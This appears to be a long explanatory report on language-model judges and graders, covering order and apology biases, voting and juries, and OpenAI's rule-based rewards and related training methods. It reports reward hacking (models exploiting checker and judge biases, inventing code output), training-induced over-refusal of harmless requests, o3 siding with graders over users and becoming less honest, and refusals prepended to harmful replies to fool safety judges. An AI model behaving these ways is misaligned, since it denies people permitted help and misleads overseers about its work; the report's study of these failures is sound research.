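When the judges compared different answers, the order of the answers had the largest effect, moving win rates by up to 29 points. An apology in an answer moved them by up to 15 points. Win rates changed by only 0.6 points between identical runs, so random variation was a smaller problem than either effect for comparing chatbots.

Three other features mattered less in the realistic test. Adding a fake source never helped an answer and lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Rewording an answer to make it longer, or ending it with an offer of further help, changed win rates by no more than 2 points. Earlier studies had found that language models favour longer answers, but those answers could also have contained more information. Here the researchers tried to keep the meaning the same when they lengthened an answer.

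Larger models weren't reliably better. The order of different answers affected the smaller model less in the Llama, Command and Mistral families, but the larger model less in the Claude and GPT-4o families. In the paper's figures, GPT-4o mini was slightly closer to the annotators than GPT-4o, and the two Command models were equally close, although the paper describes larger models as consistently closer.

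Agreement with annotators also didn't reliably predict robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but strongly favoured apologies. Apologies hardly affected Command R Plus, which had the joint lowest agreement. One possible explanation is that Command R Plus answered "Tie" more often than the other judges. That would have made it look consistent in the first test and lowered its agreement with annotators, whose instructions discouraged ties. The paper doesn't report how often each judge chose "Tie". Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

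A judge could plausibly learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety, because chatbots often apologise when they refuse harmful requests. In an ordinary test set, most apologetic answers are safe, so a judge that relied on the apology would often agree with people. Its mistake would show up only when a harmful answer began with an apology.

### What repetition can repair

If a judge's errors are random, running it several times and taking the majority verdict removes most of them. Suppose it has a 10% chance of error on a text and each run is independent. A majority of five is wrong when at least three runs are wrong:

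10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

However, a judge with an average error rate of 10% can be more likely to err on some texts than on others. It could be wrong half the time on a fifth of the texts and always right on the rest, or wrong every time on a tenth of them and always right on the rest. In either case, a majority vote over five runs would still be wrong on 10% of the texts on average. The table shows how the result of the vote depends on the chance of error for a particular text.

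| Chance of error in one run | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Voting across repeated runs returns the judge's most likely verdict more often than a single run does, so it increases the error rate on texts the judge usually gets wrong. Errors caused by a consistent preference for apologies belong near the bottom of the table.

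Experiments have found that majority voting over repeated runs modestly improves accuracy. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries matched the original articles, running each model three times with some randomness. The majority verdict was between 1.2 and 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Turning the randomness off, by setting the temperature to 0, made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run. A platform that uses this setting may therefore be slightly less accurate than one that votes, although voting takes three times as many runs and this test didn't involve harmful content.

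Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, had GPT-3.5 classify 234 German-language websites as news or not news, using ten versions of the instructions and ten runs of each. At a temperature of 1, agreement between single runs fell below an alpha of 0.8, the usual standard for reliable labels, but majority votes over five runs reached 0.85. At a temperature of 0.25, agreement between single runs was above 0.9.

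Inconsistency caused by rewording was harder to fix. Two versions of the instructions differed only in using "rate" and "rating" instead of "classify" and "classification". Alpha between their verdicts never exceeded 0.6, even when Reiss took the majority verdict from ten runs of each version. Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate of the model's usual answer to that prompt, but a different wording can change that answer.

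Zhou and colleagues tested the same limit on safety verdicts by placing a short refusal before harmful replies without changing the replies. In a single run, the refusal turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe". Taking the majority of three runs reduced the figure only to 18.2%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was more susceptible to an opening that presented the reply as course material. This opening changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts in a single run, and 11.9% were wrong in all three runs.

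The added refusal also made GPT-4o-mini less consistent. Its three verdicts differed on 10.0% of the altered replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals, probably because the refusal moved many replies closer to the model's decision threshold. A platform could therefore treat split votes as a warning and send those posts to a person, although it would miss the cases in which a judge is consistently wrong.

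Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders addresses order bias better than repeating the same order. The evaluator counts a preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of judgements but prevents a judge that always favours the second answer from deciding the result. There is no equivalent remedy for apologies, because a real apology is part of the text and may be relevant to the judgement.

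### Telling the judge to ignore tone

Changing the instructions worked much better than voting in Zhou and colleagues' test. They gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. The added refusal then changed only 1.7% of correct verdicts, down from 19.9%. The original prompt had already told the model to judge content instead of tone and warned that a reply could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, so adding the right warning isn't always enough.

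The refusal hardly affected other judges, even with the original prompt. It changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts and 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's, both below the rates at which those models' verdicts varied between runs on unaltered replies. So not every safety judge has the preference that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. But Zhou and colleagues tested only nine additions, on replies from four older chatbots, and other additions might reveal weaknesses in the judges that did well.

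Instructions may be less effective when they conflict with a judge's existing safety standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges, including general models and ones trained for safety, and found that they mostly kept to their own standard when told to use a different one. An instruction to ignore tone may be easier to follow, because the judge only has to apply its existing standard more carefully.

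### Juries of different models

Repeated runs of one model share its biases, so another option is to take a majority vote among different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three such juries. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. For the third, they chose Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed with annotators and had opposite order biases.

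The jury of small models agreed with annotators on 70% of pairs, slightly more than its best member, GPT-4o mini (69%). The jury of large models reached 71%, the same as Llama 3 70B alone. The hand-picked jury reached 70% and was the most robust of the three, but apologies and order still influenced it.

The jury members' individual results suggest why. Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer and Claude 3 Sonnet the second, so their order biases could partly cancel out. But both favoured apologies, and together they could outvote Command R Plus, which didn't. The researchers chose the members using results from the same tests they then used to evaluate the jury, so the jury might do less well on new data.

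Different models often share errors, as the HateCheck results showed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a jury of n judges provides:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. With a correlation of 1, they count as one. However many judges a jury has, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

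GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judged 300 pairs of chatbot answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human choices between such answers built for safety training. The correlation between them was 0.60, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were right on 71% of pairs on average, but their majority verdict was right on only 68%.

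The majority vote of several judges can be less accurate than the average judge. Suppose three judges each get three of ten questions wrong. If two judges, not always the same two, miss each of four questions and one judge misses a fifth, the majority is wrong on four questions, one more than any single judge. The gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is about nine pairs, which is weak evidence that voting lowered accuracy and no evidence that it helped.

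Adding weaker judges can help if they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised the effective number of judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On RewardBench, which also includes questions about factual accuracy and mathematics, the three leading models from different companies did better alone (93%) than the mixed jury (92%).

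Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit outside moderation. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and on the main dataset their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their combined vote was right on 72.0% of sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, the combined vote was right on 77.7% of pairs, compared with 84.2% for the best model.

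On the main dataset, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If nine models of that accuracy had made independent errors, almost none of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. A platform that sent human reviewers only the posts on which the models disagreed could therefore leave many shared mistakes unchecked.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, along with GPT-5.6, on posts that moderators had acted on. The models' labels mostly matched, but Gemini often chose "rude" for posts that Gemma had labelled as intolerance or a threat, and it labelled a few of them safe. If a platform put both models on a jury of three, the third model would decide those cases, so the choice of that model would determine how strictly the rule on threats was applied.

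## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: a prompted model as grader in training

A safety judge's biases can do more lasting damage when a developer trains another model on its scores, because the trained model may show the same biases in every conversation. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained chatbots with a prompted model as the grader. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

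OpenAI developed rule-based rewards partly because human labels are expensive to correct. In one of its experiments, annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. Fixing a problem like this often means collecting new labels, which a prompted grader makes unnecessary.

### From a policy to a score

The method starts with two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three kinds of reply. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for self-harm methods gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. Harmless requests,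 such as classifying a hateful text, get a full answer even when the subject is sensitive.

Mu and colleagues then broke the policies into 21 yes-or-no propositions about a reply, for instance that it contains a short apology, judges the user or includes disallowed content. Rules specify which propositions should be true of each kind of reply. The researchers had noticed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. The ten-question checklist for hate speech is based on the same idea.

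For each proposition, the grader receives a description of the policy, some worked examples, the request, the reply and an instruction to answer only yes or no. Software uses the probabilities of the two answers to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. Mu and colleagues chose a grader trained only to be helpful, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

A separate reward model, trained on people's judgements of helpfulness, scores the reply too. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

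R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ w(i) φ(i)(p, c),

where φ(i) is the grader's probability for feature i and w(i) is that feature's weight. Most features are single propositions. Five others combine several propositions, such as the probability that the reply is ideal overall. Each kind of reply has its own weights, for between 18 and 23 features.

The table applies a simplified version of the formula to three replies to a request for bomb-making instructions. All the scores and weights are invented.

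| Reply | Helpfulness score | Apologises (weight +1) | Declines (+1) | Judges the user (−1) | Disallowed content (−3) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.12 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Instructions | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −1.40 |

The helpfulness score alone would have favoured giving the instructions. In the paper's example, the model trained only for helpfulness still refused to explain how to make a bomb, but at length and in a tone the researchers classed as judgmental. The model trained with the rules apologised and declined in one sentence.

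To set the weights, OpenAI had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with disallowed content. Software then adjusted the weights to reduce the average of

max(0, 1 + R_total(p, worse reply) − R_total(p, better reply))

over all pairs of replies with a known order. A pair adds nothing to this total if the better reply leads by at least 1 point, as the short refusal does over the lecture in the table. A lead of only 0.4 would add 0.6. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. OpenAI then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a process in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

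### The size of the grader

Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to test graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the smallest took about 0.001% as much computing power to train. The table shows each grader's average accuracy on the propositions and how often the total reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
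|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 94% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Every grader made most of its ranking errors on harmless requests. OpenAI trained a medium-sized chatbot with each grader in turn. With larger graders, the chatbot refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. Mu and colleagues suggest that training with the smaller graders mostly encouraged refusal. A developer who checked only for unsafe replies could therefore conclude that a small grader worked as well as a large one.

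An accuracy of 44% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing. The results for individual propositions suggest that the smallest grader answered "yes" to almost everything. It was right about disallowed content in 7% of cases and about threatening language in 3%. The next size up was right in 93% and 98% of cases, so it probably answered "no" nearly every time. These graders could still help to rank replies because the reward uses probabilities, and a grader that always favours "yes" may give it a higher probability when it is correct.

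The same pattern makes the largest grader's accuracy less impressive on rare problems. If only about 7% of the replies contained disallowed content, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the largest grader. Of all the propositions, that grader was least accurate (83%) on whether a reply fully complied with the request, which matters most for harmless requests.

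The 94% may also be too high, since the researchers tuned the grader's prompts by hand on the same 518 replies. The measured ranking errors may likewise be too low. OpenAI used the rules, along with other automatic filters, to check that each machine-written reply had the intended traits, and generated a new reply if it didn't. Replies that the grader misread were therefore likely to drop out of the data before OpenAI measured how well the reward ranked them.

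### Human labels and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on human safety labels. Members of their team judged the results without knowing which model had written which reply. The percentages come from the paper, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% (21 of 330 unsafe) | 98.1% (5 of 268 refused) |
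| With human safety labels | 100% (none unsafe) | 84.7% (41 of 268 refused) |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% (9 of 330 unsafe) | 97.0% (8 of 268 refused) |

The paper combines the two percentages in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human labels. But the first column covers replies to all the requests, most of which were harmless and unlikely to get an unsafe answer. The counts imply only about 62 harmful requests. If all nine unsafe replies were to these requests, the rule-based model answered about 15% of them unsafely. If the first column included only harmful requests, the F1 scores would be about 91 for rule-based rewards and 92 for human labels.

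Another test used 790 requests from real chat logs that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2 classified 4.8% of the rule-based model's replies as unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on human labels and 14.3% for the one trained only for helpfulness. The rules prevented many unsafe replies, though fewer than human labels did, and caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

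Those refusals seem to have clustered on requests that look harmful. On 198 harmless questions from XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, the model trained on human labels refused about nine and the rule-based model refused one. The team's evaluation included these questions, so most of the 41 refusals by the model trained on human labels probably came from the roughly 70 other harmless requests, which the moderation model had flagged in chat logs. By this rough estimate, the model trained on human labels refused nearly half of those requests and the rule-based model refused about a tenth.

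The first model trained on the human labels had an even worse problem. It refused every harmless request in OpenAI's evaluation. The annotators were experienced and had detailed guidelines, but these didn't specify how often to include a bad refusal among the replies to a harmless request. The annotators included one for only about a third of these requests. The reward model therefore learned from three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety labels made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers corrected the imbalance by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the table's 84.7% is the result after this correction.

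Adding the rules to the repaired human reward model also helped. In a test with medium-sized chatbots, the share of harmless requests that got an answer rose from 75% to 92%. (The paper's table of raw results seems to have these column headings swapped, but its text makes the direction clear.)

OpenAI's automatic evaluation ranked the three models in the same overall order as the human evaluation, but it is weaker evidence because it reused the grader's propositions. The requests were new, and the researchers converted the probabilities to yes-or-no labels instead of using the fitted weights. Even so, if the grader wrongly classified some kind of harmless answer as unsafe, training would discourage such answers and the evaluation would count their absence as a success.

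### Which errors change the trained model

Both the paper and OpenAI's own summary warn that a biased grader could amplify its biases, but neither works out which of its errors matter most. A simple model of the score gives a partial answer. It is an analysis of the method, not a finding of Mu and colleagues. For a prompt p and a reply c, let

s(p, c) = r(p, c) + b(p, c) + ε,

where s is the grader's score, r is the reward the reply deserves, b is the grader's consistent error on that prompt and reply, and ε is noise that averages zero. The difference between two replies, x and y, to the same prompt is then

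s(p, x) − s(p, y) = [r(p, x) − r(p, y)] + [b(p, x) − b(p, y)] + noise.

If the grader takes half a point off every reply because the request mentions Muslims, the difference in score between any two replies to that request stays the same. Many training methods compare several replies to one prompt by subtracting their average score, so the penalty has no effect. OpenAI's method, proximal policy optimisation, instead subtracts an estimate of the expected score, so the penalty should largely cancel once the estimate has adjusted.

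A grader's bias doesn't cancel out if it favours one reply over another. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question deserves 1 point and a refusal deserves 0. If the grader takes off 0.8 points for quoting a slur, an answer that quotes one still scores 0.2 points more than the refusal, but training encourages it less. If the penalty is 1.2 points, the refusal scores higher and the model learns to refuse. A grader with a strong preference for apologies, like some of the safety judges, could have the same effect.

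Random grading errors mostly slow training, because they raise scores as often as they lower them. They cause more trouble if the developer keeps only the best-scoring replies. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of unsafe replies at random and a model writes eight unsafe replies to a prompt, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. OpenAI's grader should make few random errors, since its score is computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than from a randomly sampled answer. Most of its errors will therefore recur whenever it grades the same reply.

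Experiments with arithmetic support this distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums that a program could check, and added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

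Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. In one version, the checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, but its arithmetic stopped improving too early because every answer earned full marks. In another version, the word was "python". The model began to write code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

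The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes, because a model that seldom uses a rewarded word can learn to use it all the time. Developers can't learn much about this risk from a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of replies. In one study in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Models trained on the judges' scores exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

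Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in one experiment. In another, flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered one model's score by less than 4 points, while a different model collapsed at 30%. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Safety training differs in that a model can easily exploit a bias in favour of refusals, because a refusal is short and works for any request.

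A grader can cause over-refusal without making mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier that Alibaba's Qwen team used to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. In one version of the training, the chatbot earned 1 point if the classifier judged its reasoning and reply safe, and 0 otherwise. This training raised the chatbot's refusal rate with reasoning switched off from 12.9% to 96.6%. A refusal is always safe, so a perfect classifier would have rewarded the same behaviour.

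This isn't an over-refusal rate, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers the whole test, the chatbot refused about 2,135 prompts. Even if it refused every harmful one, it also refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

The Qwen team then changed the reward. Unsafe replies now scored −10 or lower, refusals scored −5 or lower, and other replies received a helpfulness score. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. One automatic judge rated 98.1% of the replies safe and another rated 86.5% safe, so how much safety the new reward preserved depends on which judge is right. The reward also penalised every refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, so the chatbot had to give a safe reply without refusing even when a user asked for help with a crime.

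### When the grader misreads a request

Rule-based rewards avoid this problem by rewarding refusals only when the request should be refused, so the method depends on classifying requests correctly. If a harmless request is misclassified as one that should be refused, the rules treat a refusal as the ideal reply and a full answer as a violation.

The effect of the grader's misreadings depends heavily on whether they are random. Suppose a full answer to a harmless request earns 1 point and a refusal earns −1, with the scores reversed if the grader considers the request harmful. If the grader misreads each request at random 10% of the time, the full answer leads by an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points. This is less than the correct 2 points, but training still favors answering every harmless request.

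If the grader instead misreads the same tenth of the requests every time, the error rate is still 10%, but refusing has a full lead of 2 points on those requests, and the model is trained to refuse them. The effect also depends on what the misread requests have in common. If they are a random mixture, the model may have difficulty learning anything from them. If most of them quote abuse in order to object to it, or are in African American English, the model could learn to refuse requests of that kind.

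In OpenAI's experiment, automatic labels determined which kind of reply each training request needed. Human labels agreed with only 90% of the automatic labels for hard refusals, so people might have put about 250 of the 2,537 requests in that category into a different category. The paper doesn't report how many of those requests people considered harmless, and some of the human labels may have been wrong.

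The rule-based model nonetheless refused only 3% of harmless requests in the team's evaluation, so these misreadings can't have caused widespread over-refusal. One reason may be that full answers still earned higher helpfulness scores. But the refusal rate could still be high for one group. Mu and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's biases, but they don't break down their results by dialect or by the group a request mentions.

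### From Constitutional AI to current graders

OpenAI's method built on earlier work at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels of harmfulness with a language model's. The model received a conversation, two replies labelled (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Each comparison used one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the chatbot.

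In this process, the preference model learns from the grader's judgements and may not reproduce them accurately, as happened with OpenAI's human labels. Rule-based rewards instead feed the grader's probabilities directly into the chatbot's training. Mu and colleagues also consider broad principles like Anthropic's too vague for a company that needs to control exactly which requests its model refuses and in what style.

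Bai and colleagues also traced over-refusal to human labels. For an earlier chatbot, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless of two replies. Evasive replies are usually harmless, so the chatbot learned to give stock answers such as "I can't answer that". Constitutional AI nearly eliminated these evasions, but with too much training, some replies became overly harsh and many ended with stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for.

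One partial remedy was to make the grader's labels less certain. When the grader reasoned step by step, it usually gave one reply a probability close to 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the chatbot's replies less extreme. This limit reduced the harm from the grader's confident mistakes, but also the influence of its correct judgements.

OpenAI later trained its o-series reasoning models to recall and apply its safety policies, according to its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024). A reward model given the text of those policies selected the examples for the first stage of training and scored replies during reinforcement learning. A bias in this grader could therefore affect the trained model through both the examples it imitates and the replies it is rewarded for.

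For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the main judgement from the request to the reply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older approach was brittle because it depended on the user's apparent intent. The reasoning model o3 refused a question about lighting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when it sounded malicious, but fully answered a more technical version that asked for the same information. The new reward is

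reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can earn a fairly high score if it explains itself and offers useful alternatives.

Misreading a request should do less damage under this scheme, because a safe and complete answer can score highly without the grader first deciding whether to expect a refusal. But the grader still sees the request and can misjudge the reply. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has a helpfulness of 1, and a polite refusal with suggestions has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1. If the grader wrongly gives the full answer a safety score of 0.4, its reward (helpfulness times safety) is 0.4, while the refusal's is 0.5. In general, the full answer earns more only if its safety score is greater than the refusal's reward divided by the answer's helpfulness.

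Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made models more helpful and improved safety on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They used a prompted model to sort the test requests by intent, and acknowledge that it sometimes labelled these ambiguous requests malicious. The results for each type of request therefore depend partly on misreadings of intent, which the new reward was meant to make less important.

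OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to build a moderator, an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its policy judgements matched those of human experts. The tool now checks outputs from products such as the video generator Sora 2. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI describes Safety Reasoner as a check on deployed systems, not as a grader for training chatbots.

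Anthropic still uses language models to judge responses for training. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses the document to create several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The new constitution puts more emphasis on reasons and judgement than the earlier list of principles did. This may help in situations the rules don't cover, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the model that ranks the responses. Anthropic's announcement didn't include error rates for these rankings.

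A small preference in a reward can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

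To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate whether or not the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused some of the models' outputs as training examples. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit.

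This reward concerned style, so the case doesn't show that a safety grader's biases would spread the same way. But the audit was right to compare scores for different outputs on the same task. A similar audit of a safety grader could compare answers that differ only in whether they quote a slur or begin with an apology. It would be most useful before training, when a developer can still correct the grader without retraining the chatbot.

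A model may also learn to follow its grader's preferences more generally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which graders rewarded a compact style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences, then measured how much more often the first copy used the compact style.

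This gap widened as the original training progressed, so later versions of the model sided with the grader more often. The gap stayed much smaller when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. What the model had learned about the grader from the documents affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's.

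These results suggest that a model might exploit a grader's bias it has read about, without discovering it by trial and error. However, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the models on documents written for this purpose. An occasional mention of a grader's bias in ordinary training data might have much less effect.
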